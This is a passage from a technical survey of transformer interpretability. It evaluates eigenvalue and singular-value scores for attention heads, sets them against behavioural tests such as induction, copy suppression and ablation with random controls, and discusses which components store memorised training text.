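$$\frac{\lVert W_Q^\top W_K\, W_O^{p} W_V^{p} \rVert_F}{\lVert W_Q^\top W_K \rVert_F \;\lVert W_O^{p} W_V^{p} \rVert_F}.$$

The Frobenius norm $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The measure is 0 if the earlier head writes only in directions that the later head's keys ignore, and it cannot exceed 1. The team subtracted the measure's average value for random matrices of the same shape.

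The software error in the 2021 paper reversed a product, which affected this measure because reversing a product can change its norm. For example, let $A$ have rows (0, 1) and (0, 0), and let $B$ have rows (1, 0) and (0, 0). Both $AB$ and $BA$ have only zero eigenvalues, but $AB$ has norm 0 and $BA$ has norm 1. As a result of the error, the software measured how much an induction head's query used the directions in which the previous-token head had written. That quantity responds strongly to induction and filters out other kinds of composition.

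The original diagram therefore showed only one significant link, K-composition with a single first-layer head. That link is just as important in the corrected diagram, but two of the induction heads also read from a head that attends to the last several tokens, so they may match more than one preceding token. Later work has tried other measures. For example, *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026) compares the sets of directions that heads' weight matrices use.

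### Induction heads in the corner of the plot

Elhage and colleagues then plotted the heads of a two-layer model by two scores, the positivity of their QK eigenvalues and that of their OV eigenvalues. For the induction heads, the QK score included the K-composition term. All the induction heads lay in the extreme corner where both scores are high, as the mechanism predicts, because the QK circuit matches identical or similar tokens and the OV circuit copies.

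This is not circular, even though the team had noticed these heads because of their K-composition. As Elhage and colleagues point out, they had selected for large composition, which gave no reason to expect positive eigenvalues in either circuit. Multiplying a matrix by -1 leaves its norm unchanged but turns a score of 1 into -1. The software error does not undermine this argument. The faulty statistic was the norm of a product with the same non-zero eigenvalues as the composed QK matrix (without the embeddings), so it could have favoured heads with large eigenvalues, but not heads with positive ones.

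### How much of the behaviour the mechanism explains

The plot shows that the weights are consistent with the mechanism, but not that the mechanism accounts for everything the heads do. Causal scrubbing can test this. An experimenter states which inputs to a component matter, then replaces all its other inputs with ones computed from unrelated text. If the hypothesis is right, the model should predict as well as before.

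Researchers applied the method to two induction heads in an attention-only model with two layers of eight heads, looking at tokens after which induction tends to help. The model's loss, a measure of its prediction error, was 0.160. It rose to 0.213 when the induction heads received a different text altogether. Each claim about the mechanism then restored some share of this gap of 0.053:

| Claim about the induction heads | Share of the gap restored |
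|---|---|
| Their values come only from the attended token's embedding | 90% |
| Their keys come only from a previous-token head that always reads the previous token | 79% |
| Their queries come only from the current token's embedding | 51% |
| All three claims together | 35% |

Much of the shortfall came from the queries. Three first-layer heads often attended to earlier copies of the current token. A copy has the same embedding as the current token, so these heads wrote much the same vector as if they had attended to the current token itself. The induction heads used that vector too. The previous-token head also often attended elsewhere in some contexts, such as after quotation marks and the articles "a" and "an".

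A more detailed account, which added these effects and allowed queries and keys to use the last three positions, restored 89%, leaving about a tenth of the gap unexplained. It also treats all the previous-token head's exceptions as alike, although they differ. The table $C$ corresponds to the simple version of the mechanism. A high score on $C$ is good evidence that a head performs induction, but $C$ leaves out much of the information the head uses to find a match.

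Heads can also match tokens that are similar but not identical. In *Progress on Attention*, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues tried to reproduce heads' attention patterns with pairs of learned query and key features. In almost every version, roughly 1,000 induction features accounted for nearly all of the reconstruction. Some matched any surname with any other, or matched syllables beginning with C or K. The team struggled to reproduce the patterns accurately with such simple features, and it regards why models attend where they do as the main unsolved problem in understanding attention.

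### QK eigenvalues in other models

Li (2026), in *Fingerprint, Not Blueprint*, computed the eigenvalues of $W_Q^\top W_K$, without the embeddings, for heads in seven models. In GPT-2 Small, the more a head behaved like an induction head on repeated random tokens, the larger the positive share of its eigenvalues tended to be, with a correlation of 0.57. This was the opposite of Li's prediction that induction heads would have strongly asymmetric QK matrices. For previous-token heads the correlation was -0.63. The induction-head result fits the mechanism, because the previous-token head has already moved A's identity to B's position, so the induction head only has to match identical tokens.

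OV copying did not correlate significantly with any of Li's QK measures in GPT-2 Small. The QK circuit therefore adds information that the copying score doesn't contain, at least in that model.

However, a head's own QK eigenvalues cannot distinguish induction heads from duplicate-token heads, which attend to earlier copies of the current token instead of to what followed them. Duplicate-token heads had a correlation of 0.59, slightly higher than that of induction heads. Composition does separate the two. For each of three induction heads in GPT-2 Small, Li ranked all 60 or 72 heads in earlier layers by K-composition, and the same known previous-token head ranked first for all three. In Pythia-410M, a previous-token head also ranked first for three induction heads, among up to 176 candidates.

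The eigenvalues of a QK matrix poorly predicted which parts of it a head needs. A QK matrix is the sum of a symmetric part and an antisymmetric part. The antisymmetric part contains the differences between $a$'s score for $b$ and $b$'s score for $a$. When Li removed this part from one induction head in GPT-2 Small, the loss on an induction task rose from 0.21 to 1.77. Removing it from most other heads made little difference, and none of the spectral measures predicted which heads would be sensitive.

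A much smaller model shows how hard a QK score can be to interpret even when the whole matrix is known. Adhikari (2025), in *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers*, trained a one-layer model with two heads on sequences that contain two names, repeat one of them and end with a marker. The model had to predict the name that occurred only once, and it learned to do so perfectly. The eigenvalues were as follows:

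| | Main QK eigenvalues | QK score | OV circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head 1 | about -5.2 and 2.3 ± 1.6i | -0.06 | copies |
| Head 2 | about -17.5, with smaller complex ones | -0.65 | half the eigenvalues positive, half complex with negative real parts |

Adhikari interprets the QK scores as roughly neutral attention in head 1 and strong inhibition in head 2. But head 1 attends to the first two names by their position, and still did so when Adhikari gave all the names the same embedding. The QK matrix in this analysis contains only token embeddings, so its eigenvalues can't reflect attention based on position. The score of -0.65 is also difficult to link to the task. In a one-layer model, the prediction depends only on attention from the final marker, which is a single row of the QK matrix, whereas the eigenvalues add up to the sum of all its diagonal entries.

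Adhikari also trained a two-layer model with one head per layer. Removing the first layer's output from the second head's queries cut accuracy by about 100%, compared with about 93% for the values and 27% for the keys. A search for K-composition alone would have missed most of what the two heads did together.

### Sorting heads by singular values

Other researchers sort heads by the singular values of the QK matrix, which measure how strongly the matrix stretches vectors in different directions. Yang, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomy-of-Heads*, divide each singular value by their sum to get shares $p_k$, and compute an effective rank:

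$$\text{effective rank} = \exp\Big(-\sum_k p_k \ln p_k\Big).$$

Two equal singular values give an effective rank of 2, while two that make up 0.9 and 0.1 of the total give about 1.4. Yang and colleagues class heads with a low effective rank as retrieval heads, which search the whole text for relevant tokens. They class the rest as streaming heads, which mostly attend to the start of the text and to recent tokens.

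In one test, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct had to find a passkey hidden in texts of 32,000 tokens. Accuracy collapsed when low-rank heads were restricted to the first 128 and last 256 tokens. The same restriction had little effect on high-rank heads, and randomly chosen heads fell in between. Singular values can therefore indicate something about what a head does without running the model on any text.

Singular values cannot replace the eigenvalue score, because they are never negative. The table with rows (2, 0) and (0, 2), in which tokens attend to themselves, has singular values 2 and 2. So do the table with rows (-2, 0) and (0, -2), in which tokens avoid themselves, and the table with rows (0, 2) and (2, 0), in which each token attends to the other. A low effective rank suggests that a head attends to something specific, but doesn't show whether it attends to copies of the current token.

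For the same reason, a QK matrix can have singular values that look random and still have only positive eigenvalues. *Singular Value Structure of Transformer Attention Heads*, an unfinished analysis, found that most GPT-2 heads had singular values close to those expected of random matrices, while larger models concentrated more of their weight in a few directions. It calls the squared singular values eigenvalues, but they are not the eigenvalues of the QK matrix and are never negative. Another classification groups the heads of Qwen3 models into six clusters by the distribution of these squared values. Six was a convenient number for the graphs, and the analysis doesn't link the clusters to what the heads do.

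Softmax further weakens the link between the scores' singular values and the attention pattern. *Spectral Degeneration of Self-Attention under Isotropic Score Geometry* (2026) constructs two tables of attention scores with identical singular values. After softmax, the two attention patterns differ even in how many of their singular values stay clearly above zero.

### Why rotary encoding leaves no single QK matrix

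Elhage and colleagues could separate tokens from positions because their models added position vectors to the inputs of the query and key matrices. The token-to-token part of the score was then the same at every distance. Many newer models, including Llama 3, use rotary position encoding instead. It groups the numbers in each query and key into pairs and rotates each pair by an angle proportional to the token's position. In the formula that *AdaRoPE* (2026) gives, leaving out a constant factor, the score becomes

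$$s_{ij} = x_i^\top \big( W_Q^\top R_{j-i} W_K \big) x_j,$$

where the rotation $R_{j-i}$ depends on the distance between the two positions. The matrix in brackets changes with that distance, so a head with a context of 2,048 tokens has 2,048 QK matrices.

With rotary encoding, a head's QK score can change completely with the distance between tokens. In the usual design, the fastest pair of dimensions rotates by one radian per token. Suppose a head has only this pair, and its query and key matrices both leave the pair unchanged. At distance $d$, leaving out the embeddings, the eigenvalues are $\cos d \pm i \sin d$ and the QK score is $\cos d$. The score is 1 at distance 0, 0.54 at distance 1 and -0.99 at distance 3, while both singular values are 1 at every distance. This may partly explain why Yang and colleagues, who derived their method without rotary encoding, found that adding it ranks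 heads almost identically. Their result doesn't show that eigenvalue scores are equally stable.

Scoring only the matrix for distance 0, where the rotation has no effect, works poorly for heads that depend on position. Li split each head's QK interaction into a part that remains at distance 0 and a directional part that makes the score differ between forward and backward distances. In all three rotary models tested, removing the directional part from a single previous-token head eliminated induction. The distance-0 matrix doesn't contain the directional part, but its eigenvalues show traces of it. For the strongest previous-token heads, these eigenvalues had unusually large imaginary parts in rotary models, but not in the four models with other position schemes.

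Some models rotate only some of the numbers in each query and key. Pythia, for example, rotates a quarter of them. *Rotary Offset Features in Large Language Models* (2025) explains that the unrotated numbers contribute a match that doesn't depend on position. They therefore have a single QK matrix to score, and they are a natural place to look for an induction head, which must recognise a match at any distance. Llama 3 8B rotates all the numbers, so a QK score requires choosing a distance or averaging over several. Slowly rotating pairs will count for more in an average over long distances because the fast ones largely cancel out.

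Rotary encoding changes only queries and keys, so each head still has one fixed OV matrix, as *RoVE* (2026) points out. The copying score can therefore be computed without choosing a distance between tokens.

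## Do the scores agree with what heads do on real text?

An eigenvalue score predicts a head's behaviour from its weights, under assumptions about the vectors the head will read. Researchers check the prediction by running the model. They can record where the head attends and which logits its output raises, or change that output and see how the model's predictions change. A head can pass one of these checks and fail another, and two versions of the same check can pick out different heads.

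### Repeated random tokens

The definition of an induction head that Olsson and colleagues use has two parts, prefix matching and copying, and each part has a score. For a string of $L$ random tokens that appears twice in a row, the prefix-matching score is the average attention from each token in the second half to the token that followed its first occurrence:

$$\text{prefix matching} = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=L+1}^{2L} A_{i,\,i-L+1}.$$

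In "harp seven moss under tin harp seven moss under tin", $L$ is 5. For the second "moss", at position 8, the formula uses the attention to "under" at position 4. A head that always puts all its attention on the right token scores 1, while one that spreads its attention evenly scores about 0.13 on these ten tokens and close to 0 on a long string. *Copy-Paste Language Models* counts heads above 0.3 as induction heads, but this cut-off is a choice, as is the one for the eigenvalue score.

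The behavioural copying score measures how much the head's actual output, multiplied by the unembedding matrix, raises the logit of the attended token relative to the other logits. It is the closest behavioural counterpart of the eigenvalue copying score, but the head reads a residual stream that includes the output of every earlier layer, rather than a bare embedding, and the score covers only tokens that the head attends to.

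Copying is hard to identify in natural text because tokens often repeat. *Copy-Paste Language Models* reports that about 60% of the tokens in a popular web corpus have appeared earlier in a context of about 4,000 tokens. When a model predicts a common word from its general knowledge of English, that word is therefore often in the prompt too, and some head may happen to attend to it. Random tokens avoid this problem, but they are artificial, and a head that copies only names or whole words may get a low score on them.

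### Names and hidden sentences

Tests with names often use sentences such as "When Anna and Tom went to the shop, Tom gave a book to", which should continue with "Anna". Researchers call this task indirect object identification, and they use the term "name movers" for heads that copy the right name to the output. The top-5 copy score tests whether a head can do this. The experimenter takes the residual stream at a name after the first MLP layer, multiplies it by the head's OV matrices and the unembedding, and checks whether the name is among the five highest logits. The score is the share of names that pass.

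This test uses vectors from real sentences but calculates what the head would write if it attended only to the name. It is therefore close to the top-k test on the OV table, and a head can score 100% without ever attending to a name.

The retrieval score uses longer prompts. In *Does Rope Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?*, Bayram (2026) hid a sentence containing a random five-character passphrase in passages from old books and asked for the passphrase at the end. The prompts were 1,024 to 8,192 tokens long. A head's score was the share of prompts in which its strongest attention, at the point where the answer begins, fell on the hidden sentence. Heads scoring above 0.1 counted as retrieval heads, and they made up between 4% and 9% of the heads in four models with seven or eight billion parameters.

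In OLMo-2-7B, masking the 87 retrieval heads reduced the share of correct answers from 100% to 0%, while masking 87 random heads made no difference. The model therefore needs at least some of the retrieval heads for this task, though not necessarily all 87.

Bayram also tried a stricter detector, which measures attention back to the hidden sentence from each token of the answer. Of the heads that either detector listed, only 22% were on both lists in Qwen2.5-7B and 47% in OLMo-2-7B. If the lists are equally long, about 36% of each list also appears on the other in Qwen2.5-7B, and about 64% in OLMo-2-7B. Random lists of the same length would share about 8% in each model, so the detectors agree to some extent.

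Both detectors measure attention to the same sentence in the same task, yet they often give different results for individual heads. So if an eigenvalue screen and a retrieval test select different heads, the retrieval test may be partly at fault.

### One head in the weights and on real text

The most detailed comparison of weights with behaviour is *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023), which studied head 7 in layer 10 of GPT-2 Small (L10H7). This head does the opposite of copying, which the paper calls copy suppression. After "All's fair in love and", earlier layers predict "love" again. L10H7 attends to the "love" in the prompt and lowers its logit, which makes "war" more likely.

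They built the OV table from the weights, using the first MLP layer's output for each token in place of the raw embedding. For 84.70% of the vocabulary, a token's own logit was among the ten that fell most when L10H7 attended to it. They then took cases where the head attended strongly to an earlier token in OpenWebText, a collection of web pages. In 78.24% of these cases, that token was among the ten whose logits the head lowered most.

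The two figures are close, so the OV table is a good guide to this head. But the first counts each vocabulary token once, however rare, while the second counts occurrences in text, where common tokens dominate. The figures could therefore be close even if the tokens the head failed to suppress were different in each test.

McDougall and colleagues also tested how much of the head's effect copy suppression accounts for. They restricted L10H7 in two ways:

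- **Output.** For each attended token, they kept only the part of the head's output that directly lowers that token's logit.
- **Attention.** They kept the contributions of the 5% of earlier tokens that the model was predicting most strongly at that point, and replaced the rest with averages.

They measured how far the model's output probabilities moved under these restrictions, $D_{\text{restricted}}$, and how far they moved when the head's whole direct contribution became an average, $D_{\text{average}}$. The share of the effect explained is

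$$1 - \frac{D_{\text{restricted}}}{D_{\text{average}}}.$$

The model kept 76.9% of L10H7's effect with both restrictions, 81.1% with the output restriction alone and 95.2% with the attention restriction alone. Copy suppression therefore describes most of what L10H7 does on ordinary web text, but leaves out nearly a quarter of its effect.

A head like L10H7 should have a negative eigenvalue copying score, because the score has the same sign as the sum of the table's diagonal. But an auditor cannot tell from a negative score when the head acts. L10H7 matters most when earlier components have already begun to copy.

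The QK circuit is harder to interpret. The team formed a query from each token's unembedding vector, which represents a prediction of that token. For 95.72% of the vocabulary, this query scored highest on the same token in the prompt. The match was much weaker when they instead formed queries from the vectors that represent the current token. A QK score based on matching the current token would therefore miss the pattern.

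The unembedding directions of predicted tokens only partly explain L10H7's attention. In another ablation, the team reduced the head's queries to these directions, and this preserved less of its effect than the attention restriction above. They also found that the unembedding direction in the residual stream had little effect on how later heads compensate for missing ones. The weights can be read as "attend to the token that the model is predicting", but when the model runs, much of the behaviour also depends on other directions.

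### Does the output follow the token?

A head might raise a name's logit without copying the name from the position it attends to, for example by making any common name more likely. An experimenter can rule this out by changing the head's input and checking whether its output changes to match.

Dahiya and Blondin (2026), in *Copying Before Suppression*, did this with Pythia models early in training. At that stage, the models tend to complete the sentence about Anna and Tom with "Tom", the repeated name. The team used separate prompts to find groups of heads that contributed to this mistake. They then replaced the heads' value vectors at the first "Tom" with vectors from a prompt that had "Anna" there. The second "Tom" stayed the same.

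The heads' output moved away from "Tom" and towards "Anna". The margin between the right name's logit and its strongest competitor's rose by 0.21 to 0.97 in the four models tested. Because the intervention changes only the value vectors, it directly tests whether the OV circuits transmit the name. It tests the heads as a group, so some heads may contribute nothing.

The same study traced suppression through training. In Pythia 160M, the head that most strongly supports the right answer at the end of training places 93% of its final-position attention on the repeated name, up from less than 1% at step 2,000. A description of a head's behaviour at one checkpoint may therefore be wrong for another, so an auditor has to score the weights that the developer released.

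A causal copying score measures how much a single head contributes to copying. The experimenter runs the model on one prompt with a repetition and one without, transfers a head's output from the first run into the second, and measures how much the probability of the repeated text rises. A rise on random tokens indicates token copying, while a rise on words that span several tokens can indicate concept copying. Feucht and colleagues used causal scores of this kind to separate token-level heads from word-level heads.

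The difference also appears in ordinary questions. In *Late Attention Layers Alone Can Copy Entity Tokens*, He, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3-8B short prompts that mention a person and then ask for the name. They stopped the other words in the prompt from attending to the name, but still let the final position attend to it. Almost half the time, the model still identified the right person but didn't repeat the exact tokens. For example, it answered "George" for "Orwell" and "J. R. R. Tolkien" for "Tolkien".

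In two of the five prompt templates, the model often gave a wrong name or none. The final position now attended less to the name in later layers. When He and colleagues restored that attention, almost all the answers again referred to the right person. Letting the other words attend to the name in only two layers, such as the fifth and sixth, also made exact copying much more common.

Exact copying in this model therefore depends partly on attention at positions other than the one where the model writes the answer. A score for the head that copies the name leaves out this earlier step. An auditor also can't use the score to determine whether the model would still express the same content in other words without that head.

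### The participation ratio as a spectral signal

The participation ratio measures how much a head's output varies between prompts. Like the eigenvalue score, it is computed from the spectrum of a matrix, but this matrix contains the head's outputs instead of its weights, so the model has to be run. The experimenter records the output at one chosen position in each of $N$ prompts and stacks the $N$ vectors as rows. The participation ratio is the effective rank of this matrix, defined as for QK matrices above except that the shares $p_i$ come from the squared singular values. ("Participation ratio" more often refers to $1/\sum_i p_i^2$.) The ratio is 1 for a head that writes the same vector for every prompt, and 20 for a head whose outputs spread equally over 20 directions.

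Xu (2026), in *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, built a recipe around this measure in May 2026:

1. Compute the participation ratio of every head at each saved checkpoint. Add up the excess over 1 across training, weighted by the growth in the logarithm of the number of training tokens, and rank the heads by the total.
2. Screen all heads for the attention pattern that the task requires. For induction, keep those that attend at least 50 times as strongly to the token after the earlier occurrence as to an average other position.
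3. Zero the selected heads' outputs together, and compare the result with zeroing the same number of random heads in the same layers.

In a 256-token prompt, a head can reach the 50-fold threshold with less than a fifth of its attention on the target. Such a head would fall below the cut-off of 0.3 in *Copy-Paste Language Models*, so the two papers' counts of induction heads are not directly comparable.

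The signal worked well in a small model. Xu trained a 51-million-parameter model on children's stories, some of which contained a code word for the model to repeat later. In one training run, the participation ratios of four heads rose from about 2 to about 22 as the model learned the task. In the fully trained model, zeroing the four heads cut accuracy from 84% to 15%, while zeroing four other heads in the same layer had no effect.

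A high participation ratio shows only that a head's output depends on the text. Heads that copy many different tokens have a high ratio, but so do heads that transform the current token in many different ways. In a GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters, the 30 highest-ranked heads included 14 that attended mainly to the current token, nine previous-token heads and only five induction heads. In Pythia 410M, only three of the 11 heads that passed the induction screen were in the top 30.

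The ranking is even less useful in models with about one billion active parameters, where 54% to 78% of heads attend mainly to the first token. Xu reports that the top ranks in these models go mostly to heads in the first two layers that respond to content in general, ahead of the heads that perform the task. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (Xu, June 2026) repeats this warning for three such models, but it is by the same author, so it isn't independent confirmation. At this scale, the attention screen finds the induction heads and could do so without the ranking.

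The May paper also claims that a constant 17% to 19% of heads do identifiable specialised work in models of 124 to 410 million parameters. The share is constant in large part because Xu counted only among the top 30 of 144 heads or the top 80 of 384, so it could never exceed 20.8%. A separate count of heads that favour the induction target over random positions gave about 18% in two Pythia models, but 5% in OLMo 1B and 27% in OLMoE, which activates only some of its parameters for each token.

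### Why ablation needs matched random heads

Zeroing random heads as a control shows how much of a loss comes from general damage to the model. In the 124-million-parameter GPT-2 model, zeroing the six highest-ranked heads cut accuracy on an induction test from 16.1% to 0.85%. Zeroing random heads in the same layers cut it to 10.6%, so roughly a third of the first drop could come from removing any heads in those layers.

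This problem is worse in early layers, because the rest of the model depends on their output. In the June study, five heads in the first layer of OLMo 1B appeared to be responsible for continuing sequences such as days of the week. Removing them reduced accuracy by 80.5 percentage points, but removing five random heads from the same layer also reduced it by 57.5 points on average, with a standard deviation of 18 over ten draws. The selected heads matter more than average, but the difference is only 23 points.

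A single random draw can also mislead. Xu zeroed a random set of heads in Pythia 1B as a control for an induction screen, and accuracy unexpectedly rose from 4% to 36%. In eight further draws, accuracy averaged 8% and ranged from 0.65% to 28%. If ablating the selected heads had caused a similar rise, a researcher without such controls might have concluded that those heads were suppressing induction.

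The starting accuracies in these tests are very low. Each prompt contains one pair of random tokens among filler, without a longer repeated passage to help the model. OLMo 1B predicted the second token of the pair in only 20 of 2,000 prompts (1%). Xu found that removing three induction heads reduced this number to one, while removing random heads instead raised it to 44. The contrast supports the claim that these heads perform induction, but it is based on only a few dozen prompts.

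Random controls don't account for compensation by other heads. When McDougall and colleagues removed the three main name movers from GPT-2 Small, later heads made up for some of the loss. L10H7 and another suppressing head accounted for 39% of this compensation, because they had less to suppress once the copied name was no longer strongly predicted.

### Copying patterns without an effect, and copying without the heads

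In the June study, Xu selected heads by their attention in the task with two names, then removed them. The table shows the change in accuracy in percentage points. The figures in brackets are the average change for ten random draws of heads from the same layers.

| Five heads removed | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE 1B-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Those that attend most selectively to the right name | +7 (+2.7) | -17 (-9.6) | -18 (-0.5) |
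| Those that attend most to the repeated name | -33 (-4.4) | -32 (-6.6) | +1 (-10.6) |

In OLMoE, the heads that attend to the right name behave like name movers. In Pythia 1B, heads with the same attention pattern seem unnecessary, and the model does slightly better without them. Xu concludes that earlier layers have already determined the answer and that these heads only read it off. Removing Pythia 1B's previous-token heads, most of which are in earlier layers, cut accuracy by 82 points.

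However, the Pythia heads that attend to the right name do contribute when the other group in the table is missing. Removing both groups together cut accuracy by 53 points, compared with 33 for removing the second group alone. Ablating one group at a time would not reveal this contribution.

Heads with a suitable attention pattern can even lower accuracy. In another task, the prompt gave the cities where two people live, and the model had to name one person's city. Removing the five Pythia 1B heads that attended most selectively to the right city raised accuracy from 49% to 86%. Four of the five mainly attended to the first token. Xu suggests that their output to the residual stream had been interfering with the task.

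These experiments selected heads by attention alone, so they don't establish how often a head with a high OV score would turn out to be unnecessary. They show that looking for copying and testing its effect can give opposite answers. The query analysis of L10H7 is closer to the eigenvalue scores, because it decoded a clear rule from the weights themselves and that rule explained only part of the head's behaviour.

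*Copy-Paste Language Models* presents the reverse case, in which a model copies well with few induction heads. Its added module scores every earlier position and turns the scores into a probability distribution over the tokens at those positions. The model's prediction is a mixture,

$$p = (1-\lambda)\,p_{\text{vocabulary}} + \lambda\,p_{\text{copy}},$$

where $\lambda$ is the weight that the model gives to copying at that point. If the module points entirely to an earlier "sat", then $p_{\text{copy}}$ gives "sat" a probability of 1. The module has query and key matrices but no OV circuit, because it passes on the token itself.

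The modified models with full attention predicted the second half of a repeated random string almost perfectly at every length tested. The comparable ordinary model did worse as the distance between the repeats grew. On a 2,048-token string, its average loss on the second half was 13.8, worse than the 10.8 it would have got by assigning every token in the vocabulary equal probability. Since the ordinary models had more induction heads, a screen restricted to attention heads would wrongly rank them above the modified models.

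### What a high score supports

A high eigenvalue copying score supports the claim that if the head attends to a token, its direct effect will tend to raise that token's logit. This holds on average over the vocabulary, and only as far as the vectors in the calculation resemble those the head reads in practice. The evidence from L10H7 suggests that OV tables can predict behaviour on real text well, at least when they include the first MLP layer. But that evidence covers one suppressing head in a small model from 2019, and the comparison used a top-ten count, not eigenvalues.

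Stronger claims require running the model. A researcher can show that a head copies in practice by finding text on which it attends to a token and raises that token's logit. To show that the model relies on the head, the researcher also has to remove it, both alone and together with heads that might compensate, and compare the loss with the loss from removing several random sets of heads from the same layers.

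Even if every head scores low, a model may still be able to copy through pairs of heads or through a separate module.

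## Which parts of a transformer produce memorised text?

A model can recite a text that is not in the prompt only if the text is stored in its weights. Researchers have searched for these weights by ablation, swapping vectors between runs and training only some of a model's parts, but their results conflict. Depending on the experiment, memorised text seems to come from one head in an early layer, from the MLP layers, from attention in the last layers or from most of the heads together.

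The disagreement arises partly because the experiments test different things. Some weights store the text, some components recognise the beginning of a passage and trigger its recall, and the model needs many other components to produce any text, memorised or not. Removing any of these can stop a recitation.

### A head that attends to rare tokens

In *Localizing Paragraph Memorization in Language Models*, Stoehr, Gordon and colleagues (2024) studied GPT-Neo 125M, which has 12 layers of 12 heads and public training data. They gave it the first 50 tokens of 13,450 training passages, each 100 tokens long. The model reproduced the remaining 50 tokens exactly for 442 passages. The comparison group was 12,422 passages for which it got at most the first ten of those tokens right.

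The team first replaced the prompt's tokens one at a time with random ones. On average, this disrupted memorised passages less than other passages, but replacing a single token could still have a large effect. In a newsletter sign-up notice, replacing "email" made the model get 45 of the 50 tokens wrong, even though the word came about 20 tokens before the model began to write.

To find the weights involved, they computed gradients. The gradient of a weight measures how much the model's prediction error would change if that weight changed slightly. Memorised passages had smaller gradients overall, but a larger share of the gradient was in the lower layers. They then looked for which weights to change to make the model forget one passage while keeping its other predictions. The largest gradients were in the value matrix of head 2 in layer 1 (the second layer, since numbering starts at zero).

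From the position where the continuation begins, that head also attended to rarer words, such as "Washington", "Subscribe" and "email", while most heads in the layer attended more to punctuation and common words. The more common a token was, the less the head attended to it (a correlation of -0.97). Stoehr and colleagues suggest that the model may use a passage's rare words as a signature for looking up the rest.

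This is a plausible trigger, but the evidence is indirect. The correlation covers all the passages in the collection, so the head prefers rare tokens whether or not the model has memorised the text. A large gradient shows that changing a weight would affect the passage, but the weight doesn't necessarily store it. When the team instead transferred vectors between runs on intact and altered prompts, other components stood out.

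A fine-tuning experiment seemed to confirm the localisation. The team updated only the 0.1% of weights with the largest gradients, for ten steps. This erased memorised passages at least as thoroughly as updating all the weights, with less damage to other passages. Updating a random 0.1% of the weights did not work.

Huang and colleagues later repeated this procedure on the same model and tried to recover the text. With the original prompt, the fine-tuned model still produced 23 of the 50 tokens on average. With the best of about 1,000 altered prompts, it produced 36 when the prompt began or ended at a different point, and 34 when one word was replaced with a similar one. For this method and one that updates all the weights, the share of passages the team recovered in full rose from 22% to 56%. Taking the best of so many attempts favours recovery, and some of the prompts included up to 20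 tokens of the continuation. Even so, a model that had lost a passage could hardly have produced it, so in many cases the fine-tuning had kept the original prompt from producing the full text without removing the text from the model.

### Training with frozen attention heads

A more direct way to find where a model stores a text is to control which weights can change while it learns the text. Huang and colleagues continued training Pythia 160M from a late checkpoint, inserting new sequences into the data at fixed intervals. They trained all the weights in one version, only the MLP layers in another, and only the attention heads in a third.

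When a sequence appeared once in every 10,000 training examples, the model with frozen heads still memorised about 40 tokens of it on average, about 80% of what the fully trainable model memorised. When sequences appeared once in every 50,000 examples, neither restricted model memorised them verbatim. The team concludes that verbatim memorisation requires the MLP layers, but that a model can largely reuse attention patterns learned from ordinary text if the sequence appears often enough.

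The comparison between the two restricted models is uneven because MLP layers contain 35% of this model's weights and attention heads only 17%. The version that trained only its heads therefore had about half as many weights to store text in. The heads may also contribute to memorisation, since the MLP weights alone were not enough when the text was repeated less often.

Unlike removed heads, the frozen heads still ran, and they carried information from the prompt to the positions where the model was writing. The experiment therefore shows that a small model can store a new text without changing its heads, but not that the model could recite the text without them.

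The same team compared a model that had memorised the sequences with a control model trained the same way but without those sequences. The control model still predicted about a quarter of the memorised tokens correctly. For the others, the team transferred internal vectors from the memorising model to the control. Transferring everything at the last layer produced the right next token 85% of the time. Transfers at a single layer could produce the next one or two memorised tokens, but almost never four in a row.

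They then gave individual MLP and attention layers of the control model the memorising model's input, and checked whether the control's own weights could still produce the memorised token. In most layers, this worked more than half as well as transferring the layer's output from the memorising model. It worked only around 30% as well in attention layers 1 and 4 and MLP layers 1 and 3, so these layers probably store some of the text. They are low layers, as in the gradient analysis of GPT-Neo. But even there, the memorised information was not cleanly separable from the rest of the model.

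### Bypassing attention in one layer at a time

Work from 2025 points to the other end of the model. Menta, Agrawal and Agarwal (2025), in *Analyzing Memorization in Large Language Models through the Lens of Model Attribution*, disabled attention in one layer at a time in two GPT-Neo and four Pythia models, with 1.3 to 12 billion parameters. Zeroing the attention output can make a model produce gibberish, so they made each position attend only to itself. If $v_j$ is a head's value vector at position $j$, the change is

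$$\sum_j A_{ij} v_j \;\longrightarrow\; v_i.$$

The head still writes to the residual stream, but it can no longer bring in information from earlier positions. The MLP layers and normalisation are unchanged.

The team used 15,000 sequences for each model family, and the models could recite more than 90% of them. GPT-Neo was given 150 tokens and had to recite the next 50, while Pythia was given 32 and had to recite the next 32. Bypassing attention in many of the later layers sharply reduced exact recitation but changed scores on five tests of reasoning and language very little. In GPT-Neo 1.3B, the effect was clearest in the last quarter of its 24 layers. Bypassing an early layer also stopped recitation, but the model then scored no better than chance and wrote strings such as "And And And".

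Menta and colleagues conclude that attention in the deeper layers is mainly responsible for memorisation. The results support a weaker claim, that verbatim recitation is more sensitive to those layers than the benchmarks are. Exact matching is an unforgiving measure. Suppose that bypassing a layer leaves each token with an independent 95% chance of being right. The chance of getting 50 in a row is then

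$$0.95^{50} \approx 0.08.$$

A slight general loss of accuracy could therefore eliminate most of a model's exact recitations, whereas a multiple-choice question only requires the model to rank the right answer first. The team also found that the share of correct tokens fell, but that share drops quickly after the first mistake because the model then continues a different text.

They support their interpretation with a theorem. For a single layer, with the MLP layer approximated by a matrix $W$, the bypass changes the output at the last position by at most

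$$(1 + \lVert W \rVert)\, M\, (1 - \alpha) + \varepsilon,$$

where $\alpha$ is the attention that the position already gave itself, $M$ is the largest distance between its vector and that of any other position, and $\varepsilon$ is the error of the approximation. A second theorem shows how a change in one layer can grow in the next. This helps explain why bypassing early layers can do more damage. However, both theorems give upper limits, so a higher limit for an early layer does not prove a larger effect. The theorems also concern the size of the disturbance and make no distinction between memorised and other text.

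The intervention was less effective on larger models. The team therefore bypassed a quarter of the layers at once, and exact recitation fell almost to zero whichever quarter they chose. Bypassing the last quarter lowered benchmark scores the least. The team did not disable any MLP layers, so the experiments can't show whether attention matters more than those layers do.

### Starting and continuing a memorised passage

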